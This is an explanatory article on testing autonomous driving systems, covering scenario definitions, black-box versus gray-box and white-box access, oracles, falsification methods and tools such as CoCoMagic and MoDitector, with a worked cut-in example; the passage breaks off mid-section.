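# Black-box, gray-box and knowledge-based testing of autonomous driving systems

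## What is being tested, and two ways to classify the tests

An autonomous driving system (ADS) is the software and hardware that drives a vehicle by sensing the road, selecting a path, and steering, accelerating and braking to follow it. Developers test these systems in simulators, on closed tracks and on public roads. Testing is hard because traffic can produce an unlimited number of situations, and because much of the software consists of trained neural networks, whose behavior engineers cannot determine by reading the code.

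Test methods differ in how much information about the system's internals the tester uses. In black-box testing, the tester observes only the system's inputs and how the vehicle drives. Gray-box testing adds some internal information, such as messages between software components, and white-box testing uses the full internals, including source code and network weights. Methods also differ in whether the test situations come from expert knowledge, recorded data, or an algorithm that searches for failures. The two classifications are independent, so a tester who knows nothing about the software can still use an expert's scenario, a recorded crash, or a search algorithm.

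### The driving system

Most of the systems in the research literature are modular. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual arrangement. A sensing module collects data from cameras, radar, satellite positioning and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A perception module uses these data to locate the vehicle and identify the lanes, traffic lights and other road users around it. A prediction module estimates where those road users will go next. A planning module chooses a route, then a maneuver such as following or changing lanes, then a precise path with speeds and steering angles. A control module turns that path into steering and braking commands. The modules exchange messages over a shared software layer. Apollo, the open-source system of the Chinese company Baidu, uses CyberRT for this layer, and Autoware, which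 began at Nagoya University, uses ROS, a widely used robotics framework. A tester with access to this layer can see what the perception module output and when.

In an end-to-end system, one trained model turns sensor data into a path or control commands, with no such layer in the middle. A tester could trace a collision through five sets of messages in Apollo, but for the same collision in an end-to-end system may have only the camera images and the steering command to examine.

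Every ADS short of full automation has an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its designers intend it to work. The engineering body SAE International ranks driving automation from level 0 to level 5, and the ODD matters most at levels 3 and 4. A level 3 system drives within its ODD but needs a person ready to take over, while a level 4 system handles its own failures there, as a local driverless taxi must. At level 5 the ODD is unlimited, according to ISO 34503, the international standard for specifying ODDs. The ODD limits what testers need to check, so a crash in snow is not evidence against a system that has correctly refused to drive in snow.

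### A cut-in, worked through

Testers mostly work with scenarios, which are sequences of traffic scenes. *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios* (Song, Engström and Runeson, 2023) follows the common definition, in which each scene contains the fixed surroundings (road, roadworks, anything that blocks the view) and the road users with their actions. There is no agreed length for a scenario, but *Survey on Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (Riedmaier, Ponn and colleagues, 2020) gives a typical length of around ten seconds.

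Suppose the ego vehicle, the one driven by the ADS under test, is travelling on a motorway at 25 m/s (90 km/h). A car in the next lane, travelling at 15 m/s, moves over in front of it. The ADS needs 0.5 s to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². How large must the gap be at the moment of the cut-in to avoid a collision?

Only the difference in speed counts, and that is 10 m/s. While the ADS reacts, the gap shrinks by 10 × 0.5 = 5 m. Braking then takes 10/6 ≈ 1.7 s to remove the speed difference, and during that time the gap shrinks by a further 10²/(2 × 6) = 8.3 m. With Δv for the speed difference, t for the reaction time and a for the braking:

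$$g_{min} = \Delta v \, t + \frac{\Delta v^2}{2a} = 10 \times 0.5 + \frac{10^2}{2 \times 6} = 13.3\ \text{m}$$

At a gap of exactly 13.3 m, the bumpers touch just as the two cars reach equal speed, and any larger gap is safe. The calculation assumes that the other car holds its speed, that the ego vehicle holds its own speed until it brakes, and that the braking is constant and at full strength from the start. If the other car instead brakes to a standstill at 6 m/s² from the moment it cuts in, the smallest safe gap rises to 45.8 m.

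A rule of this form is already in force in Regulation 157 of UNECE, the United Nations commission that issues vehicle regulations. The regulation covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed within a lane. Such a system must avoid hitting a slower car that cuts in and holds its speed whenever the time to collision (the gap divided by the speed difference, Δv) exceeds Δv/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s. Multiplying this threshold by Δv gives the formula above with 0.35 s in place of 0.5 s, or 11.8 m for the example. The requirement applies only if the other car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 s before the time to collision is measured, which happens when the car's front wheel is 0.3 m past the lane marking.

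### From a sentence to a test

Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, proposed describing scenarios at three levels of detail, because different stages of development place contradictory demands on them. Experts who analyze hazards need natural language, such as "a slower car cuts in ahead of the ego vehicle", which a simulator cannot run. Engineers who write technical requirements need ranges of physical quantities, and a test rig needs exact values. Most later work has adopted these three levels.

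A functional scenario describes a situation in words from a fixed vocabulary. In an example from Menzel and colleagues, a car follows a truck in the right lane of a two-lane motorway, on a curve. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters, each with a range of values. In this example, the parameters are the lane width, the curve radius and the positions of both vehicles along the lane. A logical scenario may also include probability distributions and conditions. For instance, "follows" becomes the condition that the truck's position is greater than the car's. A concrete scenario gives each parameter a single value.

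For the cut-in, the logical scenario might specify ranges of 20 to 36 m/s for the ego vehicle's speed, 10 to 30 m/s for the other car's speed and 5 to 60 m for the gap. One concrete scenario within these ranges is 25 m/s, 15 m/s and 12 m. Because the ranges are continuous, they contain infinitely many concrete scenarios, and most methods in this field are ways to choose among them. A realistic test needs far more than three parameters, which Riedmaier and colleagues organize using a five-layer model: the road, the traffic infrastructure, temporary changes to either, the objects (including other vehicles), and the environment, such as the weather.

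The scheme is used in industry. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) mentions a car manufacturer that used a UN regulation to specify logical scenarios for an automated lane keeping system. The same paper finds the word "concrete" ambiguous and separates scenarios that fix only attributes from those that fix whole trajectories. In the cut-in example, a full trajectory specifies how sharply the other car swerves, which the three numbers leave open. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) similarly distinguishes a functional ODD, described in words, from a logical ODD, defined by parameters, and treats a mismatch between them as a major source of gaps in a specification. For example, "light rain" may be turned into a limit in millimeters per hour that excludes some of what drivers would call light rain.

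A concrete scenario fixes every value but does not specify how the ego vehicle will behave, so its outcome remains open, as *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) points out. The scenario becomes a test case only when it is combined with pass and fail criteria, a definition that *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) takes from the international standard on hazards that arise without any equipment fault. The rule that applies those criteria is the oracle.

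The choice of oracle can change the result of a test. If the cut-in is run with a gap of 11 m, the ego vehicle in the example brakes as designed but still hits the other car, with a speed difference of 5.3 m/s. The system fails under the oracle "no collision" but not under the cut-in rule of Regulation 157, because the duty to avoid the collision begins at a gap of 11.8 m. At 12 m, the speed difference at impact is only 4 m/s, but the system fails under both oracles.

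Gaps of this size make the cut-in a critical scenario, one that could lead to harm and is therefore worth testing. Riedmaier and colleagues say testers can leave out the opposite case, in which a car cuts in far ahead and drives faster than the ego vehicle, because testing it provides no information about safety.

The simulation also has to be closed-loop, meaning that the system's actions change what happens next. When the ego vehicle brakes, the simulated gap must shrink more slowly, and the next simulated sensor reading must reflect the change. A recording cannot respond to the system's actions in this way. Shadow mode, in which a manufacturer runs a new ADS passively in customers' cars with live sensor input but no control over the brakes, has the same weakness. If the passive system would have braked where the car drove on, other road users might have acted differently too, and Riedmaier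 and colleagues conclude that shadow-mode results have only limited validity.

### What the tester can see

The terms black-box, gray-box and white-box, which describe a tester's access to a system, come from general software testing. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, lists gray-box testing as another name for *focused testing*, which assumes "some knowledge of the internal structure" of the object under test. *White Box Testing*, in the same glossary, assumes "explicit and substantial knowledge" of that structure. Black-box testing checks what the software does without considering how it works internally.

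Suppose a simulated cut-in with a gap of 15 m ends in a collision, although 13.3 m should have been enough. A black-box tester knows the speeds, the gap and the force of the impact, and can infer that the system reacted too late or braked too gently. A gray-box tester can also read the time stamps on the messages between modules, and finds that perception reported the other car 0.4 s late, so braking began after 0.9 s. With that delay, the smallest safe gap is 17.3 m, which explains the collision. To explain the delay itself, a white-box tester can read the tracking code and find, for example, that the code discards any new object until the object has appeared in several consecutive camera frames.

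The glossary defines access by what the tester knows, but other writers define it differently. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, call a system a black box if its model is unknown "or is too complex to explicitly reason about". By this definition, a small neural network can be a white box, since an analyst can prove properties of it from its weights. A network with millions or billions of parameters is generally too large for that and needs black-box validation, even if the testers trained it themselves. "Black-box" here describes the method, so a developer with full access to the source code is still doing black-box testing if the test doesn't use the code.

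Specialists in fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of random or malformed inputs, focus instead on the feedback from each run. Ghinami, Pontes Tresolavy and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Embedded Fuzzing with Peripheral-Accurate SystemC Virtual Prototypes*, describe black-box fuzzers as those that get no feedback from the program's execution. Gray-box fuzzers get a little, typically a record of which parts of the code ran, and white-box fuzzers rely on extensive analysis of the program. Taken literally, this conflicts with the definition used by Corso and colleagues, who count an algorithm as black-box even if it runs the cut-in, notes how closely the vehicles missed each other and uses that to pick the next gap. Their definition is more useful for driving systems, because testers can measure the distance between two cars without looking inside the system.

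The label also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system under test. Feeding images to the perception module and checking the list of objects it returns is a black-box test of that module, but a gray-box test of the complete ADS, because it uses an internal message. Tang and colleagues survey tests of single modules separately from tests of the whole vehicle, as does *A survey of testing automated driving system* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

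### Where the tests come from

Knowledge-based testing derives scenarios from experts, traffic law, standards, hazard analysis or physics. The 13.3 m gap is a knowledge-based test value because it comes from physics. Data-driven testing derives scenarios from recorded driving, crash reports or models trained on them, and might instead use the gaps that drivers leave when they cut in. Search-based testing uses an algorithm to choose the next scenario based on the results of earlier runs.

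Any of the three can go with any degree of access. The grid gives one method for each combination.

| | Knowledge-based | Data-driven | Search-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Black-box** | Stage the cut-in from Regulation 157 and check for a collision | Rebuild a reported crash in a simulator and see whether the ADS avoids it | Vary gap and speeds, moving toward runs in which the vehicles pass closer |
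| **Gray-box** | Put a position error that engineers think plausible into the perception module's messages | Replay a recorded drive and compare the predicted paths of other cars with the paths they took | Mutate input messages and keep those that make new parts of the code run |
| **White-box** | Read the planner's braking rule and write a cut-in on either side of each threshold in the code | Run recorded images through the perception network and log which of its units respond | Follow the network's gradients to a small image change that makes it miss the other car |

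Researchers have built most of these. Song and colleagues cite a team that used language processing to turn accident reports into simulations. Riedmaier and colleagues describe MOBATSim, a traffic simulator in which testers inject errors such as inaccurate sensor data and trace their effect on safety. They also describe a method that flags difficult moments in camera recordings by measuring how far road users departed from their predicted movement. Ghinami and colleagues apply the gray-box search to the control software of a drone and a balancing robot. Corso and colleagues note that a search without the black-box assumption can use gradients, which show how a small change in the input would alter the output.

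Formal verification fits none of the nine cells because it does not pick scenarios, though it does need white-box access, since the analyst works on a mathematical model of the system. Riedmaier and colleagues distinguish it from testing and falsification, using definitions adapted from a 2016 overview by Kapinski and colleagues. Testing checks whether the system meets its safety requirements in a finite set of concrete scenarios. Falsification looks for one scenario in which the system violates them. Verification proves that the system meets them in every scenario of the ODD. For the idealized car in the cut-in, the safe-gap formula amounts to a verification, because it determines whether each possible gap is safe. An actual ADS, with a perception network in the loop, has no such formula, and Riedmaier and colleagues judged in 2020 that formal verification did not yet scale to complex systems.

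### Why the same method carries different labels

The columns of the grid are less distinct than its rows, because a search needs a defined range of scenarios to search. If an algorithm varies the gap between 5 and 60 m, those limits came from an expert or a data set. Riedmaier and colleagues build their taxonomy around this point and arrange it in the order of the work. Abstract knowledge or recorded data feeds methods that generate or extract scenarios, and these methods fill a scenario database. A selection method then takes concrete scenarios from the database, a simulator or test track runs them, and an assessment follows. Selection methods are either "testing-based", which sample the scenario space so as to cover it, or "falsification-based", which look for cases that break the system. In this taxonomy, search belongs to a later step than knowledge and data, so it is not an alternative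 to them.

Song and colleagues credit their list to Riedmaier and colleagues, but structure it differently, treating knowledge-based, data-driven and search-based approaches as three parallel ways to obtain scenarios. They chose it for their interviews with practitioners because they found it general and intuitive. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives the same three. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* divides the field into four classes: deduction from expertise, learning from existing data, exploration of the parameter space with parameters that stay constant during a scenario, and exploration with parameters that change during it.

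The flat list is easier to remember and causes few problems when each method does one thing, but it doesn't suit methods that combine several, which are common. Riedmaier and colleagues describe work by de Gelder and Paardekooper, who assessed an adaptive cruise control by fitting probability distributions to the parameters of real-life scenarios and then sampling from them with a technique that favors critical cases. On the flat list, this method must be labeled either data-driven or search-based. In the staged scheme, it counts as data-driven at the stage where scenarios enter the database and as selection at the stage where they are taken out. Neither label shows how much of the cruise control's software the tester needs to see.

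## Black-box testing

In a black-box test, the tester sets up a scenario, a simulator or a real vehicle runs it, and an oracle decides whether the system passed. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) uses the same three stages to describe the 32 papers it reviews.

### One test from start to finish

To test the cut-in with a gap of 15 m, the tester opens a simulator such as CARLA, an open-source program built on a game engine, and chooses a map with a motorway. The ego vehicle starts at 25 m/s with a route to follow. The other car drives at 15 m/s in the next lane and is set to change lanes when it is 15 m ahead. The tester must also set the weather, daylight and any other traffic, even if the test is not about them.

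Once the run starts, the simulator works in short steps. At each step, it computes what the cameras, radar and lidar would measure and sends this data to the ADS. The ADS returns steering and braking commands, and the simulator moves both cars accordingly. In *FuzzSense*, Roberts, Teply and colleagues (2025) ran Autoware in the AWSIM simulator at about 30 frames a second, or one every 33 milliseconds.

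After the run, the tester has a log of positions and speeds. If the ego vehicle reacts after 0.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s², as in the earlier example, the log contains these values:

| Time since cut-in (s) | Speed difference (m/s) | Gap (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 15.0 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 10.0 |
| 1.0 | 7 | 5.75 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 3.0 |
| 2.0 | 1 | 1.75 |
| 2.17 | 0 | 1.67 |

The gap never falls below 1.67 m, so the run passes the "no collision" oracle. The verdict would be the same whether a modular or an end-to-end system produced this log.

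### Three tasks

Corso and colleagues describe every test of this kind with the same elements. The system is the ADS, and the environment is everything else in the simulation. The safety property, written ψ, is the requirement, such as "no collision". The disturbances, written **x**, are whatever the tester can change in the environment to make the system fail. A disturbance can be a single number, such as the gap, or a sequence, such as how hard the other car brakes at each step.

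Because the system and the environment stay fixed, the disturbances alone determine what happens:

$$\mathbf{s} = f(\mathbf{x})$$

Here **s** is the sequence of states the simulated world passes through (the rows of the table), and *f* is the whole closed-loop simulation, which the tester can run without knowing its formula. The probability density *p*(**x**), based on expert judgment or data, describes how likely each disturbance is in real traffic. Corso and colleagues define three tasks.

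Falsification, which needs only one violation, becomes:

$$\text{find } \mathbf{x} \ \text{ such that } \ f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi$$

Most-likely failure analysis looks for the violation that is most probable in traffic:

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{x}} \; p(\mathbf{x}) \ \text{ such that } \ f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi$$

Failure probability estimation asks how often violations occur. The indicator **1** equals 1 for a run that violates ψ and 0 for any other run, and the expectation averages it over disturbances drawn from *p*:

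$$P_{fail} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi\}\right]$$

Suppose the tester varies only the gap, and the density rises in a straight line from zero at 5 m to a peak at 30 m, then falls in a straight line to zero at 60 m. Every gap below 13.3 m ends in a collision. Any of these gaps completes the falsification task, even 6 m, at which hardly any driver in this model would cut in. The most likely failure is a gap just under 13.3 m, since the density is still rising there. The failure probability is the area under the density between 5 and 13.3 m:

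$$P_{fail} = \frac{(13.3-5)^2}{(60-5)(30-5)} \approx 0.05$$

An engineer looking for bugs may need only the 6 m failure, whereas certification depends more on the 5% failure probability. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) note in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* that estimating this probability also accomplishes the other two tasks, because it produces a distribution of failures from which one can pick any example or the most likely one. When failures are rare, estimation requires more runs than the other two tasks, though special sampling methods can reduce the number.

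All three tasks assume a requirement that a single run can refute, such as "the car never hits anything", which one collision disproves. A simulation cannot refute "the car eventually reaches its destination", because a car that has not arrived when the simulation stops might still arrive later, so testers add a deadline. For example, Corso and colleagues give the requirement that the distance to the goal must fall below 10 feet at some point in the next 100 seconds.

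### Scoring a near miss

A tester could draw disturbances at random until one causes a failure, but this takes a very long time if failures are rare. A pass/fail verdict doesn't help the tester choose the next run, since a cut-in at 60 m and one at 14 m both count as passes. Testers therefore use a cost function *c*(**x**), whose value gets smaller as a run gets more dangerous and drops below a threshold exactly when the run violates the requirement. Falsification then becomes a search for the disturbance with the lowest cost.

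For collisions, a common cost is the miss distance, the closest that the two vehicles come during the run. In the cut-in example it equals the initial gap minus 13.3 m:

| Initial gap (m) | Verdict | Miss distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Pass | 16.7 |
| 20 | Pass | 6.7 |
| 15 | Pass | 1.7 |
| 12 | Fail | 0 (impact at 4 m/s) |

After testing gaps of 30 m and 20 m, an algorithm can infer from the scores that shorter gaps are more dangerous, without any information about reaction times or brakes. Below 13.3 m the simulated cars collide and the distance is always zero, so the score cannot rank crashes by severity. The tester needs another quantity for that, such as the speed at impact.

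Miss distance does not suit requirements that combine several conditions or involve time limits. For these, testers often use signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. With *d* for the gap and a box for "always", the requirement that the gap stay positive for ten seconds is:

$$\psi = \Box_{[0,10]}\,(d > 0)$$

A run's *robustness* is the margin by which it satisfies such a formula. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) explains that robustness is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) lists the rules for calculating it. For a condition of the form "value at least threshold", the robustness is the value minus the threshold. For two conditions joined by "and", it is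 the smaller of their margins, and for "or" it is the larger. "Always" works like a long chain of "and", so its robustness is the smallest margin over the whole period.

The run with the 15 m gap therefore has a robustness of 1.67. If the requirement is instead to keep at least 2 m away, the robustness is 1.67 − 2 = −0.33, and the same run fails. Minimizing robustness is the usual way to set up falsification, according to *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026).

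Robustness can also mislead a search. Corso and colleagues warn that variables with large values may dominate it. Two cars collide only if they overlap both lengthwise and sideways, so they are safe if the lengthwise gap *or* the sideways gap is positive. The robustness of an "or" condition is the larger of the two values. While the other car is still in its own lane, 15 m ahead and 1 m to the side, the robustness is 15. If that car drifts to within 0.1 m of the ego vehicle's path, the robustness is still 15, so it doesn't guide the search toward the collision. Rescaling the variables helps only if the tester knows their ranges in advance.

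Some systems give only a pass-or-fail result. Moss and colleagues tested a neural network that finds runways in camera images for an autonomous cargo aircraft. They varied the aircraft's angle of approach and its distance from the runway, and observed only whether the network missed the runway. They fitted a statistical model to the results to estimate the chance of failure at untested angles and distances, then used those estimates to choose where to test next.

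### What a black-box test still needs

A black-box tester needs a running version of the system and a way to feed it inputs and read its outputs. Roberts and colleagues placed a program between AWSIM and Autoware that had full control of the sensor data and could read the steering commands. For each scenario, they first recorded an undisturbed drive, the "golden run", then added false lidar points and looked for deviations. Points about 30 m ahead and outside the lane caused no unsafe change. Points in the middle of the vehicle's path led Autoware to plan a lower speed, and points directly in front of the vehicle brought it to a complete stop. Roberts and colleagues call this test black-box, but it used a little internal information, because they got the planned speed from Autoware's display of its intended path.

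The tester also needs control over the surroundings, but that control is incomplete. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) reports that CARLA does not record how many of the requested pedestrians and vehicles it placed in the scene, so a tester who asks for 50 pedestrians may get fewer without knowing it. Simulation time also limits how many tests can be run. The scenarios in that work averaged about 13 minutes each, and the longest took over two hours to simulate a few minutes of driving. At 13 minutes a run, 500 runs would keep one simulator busy for four and a half days.

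A method that treats the ADS as a black box may still need access to the simulator's internal state. Some search methods need only one safety score per run. Others build up a failure step by step and must know where every vehicle is at each moment, and some of these must also be able to restart the simulation from a chosen point. Corso and colleagues sort algorithms partly by these needs. Stanford AI Lab describes a team that found failures in an aircraft collision avoidance system without access to the simulator's state, influencing events only through the seed of the random number generator. This arrangement suits a company that wants an outside test without revealing how its product works.

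The same simulated test can also give different results from one run to the next, even with a fixed seed. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) explains that physics calculations, image rendering and parallel processes can all introduce variation. Testers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails with nothing changed. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which a third of the driving scenarios run in CARLA were potentially flaky. As a remedy, *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running each test in two different simulators and placing more trust in results on which they agree.

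On a test track or a public road, the tester needs different things:

| | What the developer must supply | What the tester controls | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulation** | Software that accepts simulated sensor data | Everything the simulator can model | Simulated sensors and physics differ from real ones |
| **Closed track** | A working vehicle | The other road users and the layout, but not the weather | Each run is costly, and some are dangerous |
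| **Public road** | A working vehicle | Little beyond the route and the time | Rare events seldom occur |

Tests that require less from the developer also give the tester less control. An outsider who can obtain the finished car can test it on a track without an interface from the manufacturer, but must stage every cut-in with real vehicles. In a simulator, the same outsider could run thousands of cut-ins, but only if the manufacturer agrees to provide the software or connect it to the simulator. Zhong and colleagues also describe hardware-in-the-loop testing, an intermediate approach in which physical components of the vehicle run against a simulated world.

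### Judging a run without knowing the right answer

A collision is easy to detect, but many faults do not cause one. It is much harder to judge whether 30 km/h is the right speed past a crowded bus stop in the rain, because several speeds may be acceptable and experts may disagree. Software engineers call this difficulty the oracle problem, and black-box testers have two main ways to work around it.

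Metamorphic testing checks how the output changes when the input changes. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) explains it with a program that computes sines. A tester who does not know the sine of some number *x* cannot check the program's answer directly. But the sine of *x* + 2π must be the same as the sine of *x*, so if the program gives two different answers, it has a fault. The rule that links the two runs is a metamorphic relation. For a driving system, one relation is that the vehicle should go more slowly if the weather changes from sunny to rainy and all else stays the same. The tester can check this without knowing the correct speed in either case.

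Such relations usually come from experts, although *AutoMT* (2025) describes a system that uses language models to derive them from traffic rules. They also have to allow for small differences in output. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) covers tests in which engineers insert an extra vehicle into recorded lidar data and expect the system to detect all the other objects exactly as before. Requiring an exact match produces many false alarms, because the detected positions shift slightly even when nothing is wrong.

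Differential testing runs two versions of a system through the same scenario and flags any difference in behavior. This suits developers who update their software often and want to know what an update has changed. But a difference does not show which version is better, and the method misses faults that both versions share.

### CoCoMagic

Yousefizadeh and colleagues combined the two methods in a tool called CoCoMagic. It looks for situations in which one version of a driving system breaks a metamorphic relation and the other does not, or breaks it less badly. The tool needs only black-box access and finds its scenarios by search, though the relations come from earlier research and some starting scenarios can come from recorded simulation runs.

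Each test consists of a source scenario and a change to it, such as an added pedestrian. Both versions drive the original scenario and the changed one. For each version, the tool computes the extent of violation *E*, which is positive if the version breaks the relation and grows with the size of the breach. The score of the test is the difference between the two versions:

$$\mathit{Diff} = \left|\,\max(E_{new}, 0) - \max(E_{old}, 0)\,\right|$$

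In a hypothetical example, suppose the relation requires speed to drop by at least 1 m/s when a pedestrian appears, and both versions drive at 8 m/s without one. The old version slows to 3 m/s, well below the 7 m/s limit, so its violation is zero. The new version slows only to 7.5 m/s, so its violation is 0.5 and the score is 0.5. An update that repaired the same fault would also score 0.5, because the formula does not account for the direction of the change.

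The experiment in the CARLA simulator used InterFuser, an end-to-end system that combines camera and lidar data. The old version was the published model, and the new one was that model retrained on additional data. Under five of the eleven relations, the vehicle should slow down, for instance at night or behind an added vehicle. Under the other six, its steering should stay the same, for instance when the obstacle ahead changes in size. CoCoMagic searches by evolving a population of scenarios and a population of changes side by side. Yousefizadeh and colleagues compared it with random search and an ordinary genetic algorithm, running each method ten times with a budget of 500 scenario evaluations.

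For the relations about slowing down, CoCoMagic's tests scored 1.55 on average, against 1.11 for random search and 1.01 for the genetic algorithm. CoCoMagic also found distinct cases sooner, and its searches took 7.4 hours on average, against about 9 for the others. The genetic algorithm did better only when the comparison counted mild differences and required the cases to be very different from one another.

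In one source scenario, the vehicle crosses an intersection in clear weather. The changed scenario adds rain and a pedestrian on the crosswalk. The old version slowed and stopped at a safe distance, while the retrained version kept its speed and passed close to the pedestrian, with a violation score of 1.14. According to the paper, no collision occurred, so a "no collision" oracle would have passed both versions.

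Flaky simulation affected the results here too. When a first run showed a violation above 0.2, the tool repeated the run twice and took the median of the three values. Of 412 differences that first exceeded the threshold, 53 disappeared on repetition, a false alarm rate of 12.9%. The tool did not repeat first runs that fell below 0.2, so it missed any real violation that chance had pushed below the threshold.

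Making the tests more realistic also made the search less effective. Yousefizadeh and colleagues recorded about 800 situations from InterFuser's ordinary simulated drives. They then tried starting the search from these situations and penalizing tests that differed too much from them. With both measures, the tests were 47% closer to the recorded situations than with neither, but the search found 34% fewer distinct cases and the average score fell by 35%.

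Yousefizadeh and colleagues argue that a violated relation confirms a safety-relevant problem, even though a satisfied one does not rule out faults. This is true only if the relation is valid in the scene being tested, and some of the eleven are open to doubt. Under one, the steering should stay the same when the ego vehicle's position changes, and they suggest applying it by starting the vehicle in a different lane. But steering differently is reasonable if the obstacle is no longer in the vehicle's lane, so testers need to check the recording before reporting a violation of this relation as a bug.

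### Strengths and limits

The main argument for black-box testing is that it works on almost any driving system. Zhong and colleagues reviewed papers that applied it to emergency braking, adaptive cruise control, Apollo and neural networks that steer directly from camera images. They included driver-assistance features alongside full driving systems partly because the black-box test methods for the two are so similar. Black-box testing is also useful to outsiders because it doesn't require access to the software's internals. Stanford AI Lab expects both the engineers who build the systems and the organizations that assess safety for regulators to rely on it.

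End-to-end systems strengthen the argument, since they give a tester fewer intermediate results to check. Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, asked practitioners at a car manufacturer to rate twelve open questions about testing. The two highest-rated, at 4.4 out of 5 each, were how a system's architecture affects how it should be tested and how to argue that testing of an end-to-end system is complete. When the researchers presented CoCoMagic in a workshop, practitioners thought it could support regression testing, which checks that an update has not broken something that used to work. This was a first reaction, and the company had not tried the tool.

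A black-box test is least informative when it finds no failures. If a tester draws 500 cut-ins at random from realistic traffic and sees no failure, the result rules out failure rates above 0.6% with 95% confidence, because a system that failed 0.6% of the time would still have a 5% chance of passing all 500 runs (0.994⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). That bound is far too weak for a maneuver that a fleet meets many times a day. If a search algorithm chose the runs, the calculation does not apply, because the runs are no longer a random sample of traffic. Stanford AI Lab lists how much confidence to draw from an unsuccessful search among the field's unsolved problems. The test also cannot reveal failures that depend on something the tester did not vary. For example, if the ADS misjudges only cars that tow a trailer, no combination of gap and speeds will reveal the fault.

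A failure is much stronger evidence if it is repeatable and the simulation is accurate, but the test does not explain why it happened. A black-box search may also keep finding failures of the system's weakest module while others go untested. To help, CoCoMagic extracts rules from its results. According to one rule, the retrained InterFuser tends to do worse when it is moving slowly and a pedestrian on the left is extremely close. Four industry experts gave such rules an average rating of 4.0 out of 5 for ease of understanding and 3.8 for usefulness in deciding what to test next. The rules describe the conditions of a failure but not its cause, and Yousefizadeh and colleagues offer them only as starting points. In the pedestrian example, the developer has to look inside the system to find out whether the retrained model failed to detect the pedestrian or detected the pedestrian and still chose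 the wrong speed.

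## Gray-box and white-box testing

Gray-box and white-box methods use internal information to find out why a test failed. Some also use it to choose the next scenario.

### What partial access can mean

As in the earlier cut-in example, suppose that perception reports the other car late, this time by 0.5 s. The smallest safe gap rises from 13.3 m to 18.3 m, so a test with a gap of 15 m ends in a collision. From outside, the tester can see that the ego vehicle braked late, but not whether perception, planning or control caused the delay. The time stamps on the internal messages separate these cases. In this hypothetical run, they might read as follows:

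| Message | Normal run (s after cut-in) | Faulty run (s after cut-in) |
|---|---|---|
| Perception reports the other car | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Prediction places it in the ego vehicle's lane | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Planning outputs a braking path | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Control sends the brake command | 0.5 | 1.0 |

All four messages are 0.5 s late, and the earliest of them comes from perception. The other three modules took no longer than usual, so the developer does not need to change them.

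Messages are the most common form of partial access, but testers also work with logs, code coverage and the conditions in the planner's code. These differ in what the developer has to hand over:

| Information | What it shows | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Module messages | Detected objects, predicted paths, planned path and commands during the run | A connection to the shared software layer |
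| Logs | The same data after the run, often with error codes | The recordings and a description of their format |
| Code coverage | Which functions, lines or branches ran | A specially compiled version of the software |
| Decision conditions | The values that the planner compares before it stops, yields or changes lane | The source code and someone who understands it |

Logs can be useful even when the test was black-box. In *Driving Quality-Guided Fuzzing*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2022) present DriveFuzz, a tool that varies the scenario and monitors only the vehicle's movements. After each failure, they replayed the recorded data and checked, in order, whether the sensors read the surroundings accurately, whether perception interpreted the readings correctly, whether the planner found a feasible path, and whether the controller issued the right commands.

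In one run, Autoware left its planned path during a left turn and hit a building. The recorded commands showed that Autoware had steered further and further left as it drifted, and that the CARLA simulator had not applied the steering properly. Without the commands, a tester would probably have reported a bug in Autoware. Two more of the 33 new bugs the team found were faults in CARLA.

### Tracing a failure to one module

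Working through recordings by hand is slow when a search produces hundreds of collisions. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) automated the diagnosis in *MoDitector* and used it to steer the search toward failures of a chosen module. They tested Pylot, an open-source modular system, in CARLA. The four base scenarios were merging onto a highway, taking an exit ramp, and turning left or right at an intersection without traffic signals.

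Before building the tool, they ran two experiments to see whether existing methods were good enough. In one, they ran two black-box search tools, AV-Fuzzer and BehAVExplor, for six hours each and checked every module for errors that preceded each failure. Of BehAVExplor's 265 failures, 190 had no single module at fault, typically because several modules had errors. For AV-Fuzzer, the figure was 47 of 98. Prediction accounted for 57 of BehAVExplor's 75 single-module failures. Control accounted for only five across both tools, so a developer who wanted to improve that module would have had few failures to study.

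The other experiment tested the opposite approach, in which engineers look for errors in each module separately. Wang and colleagues took 100 scenarios that Pylot had driven without trouble and added random errors to the output of one module at a time. They shifted or resized the boxes that perception draws around objects, and moved points on the predicted or planned paths. Then they counted how often the vehicle failed:

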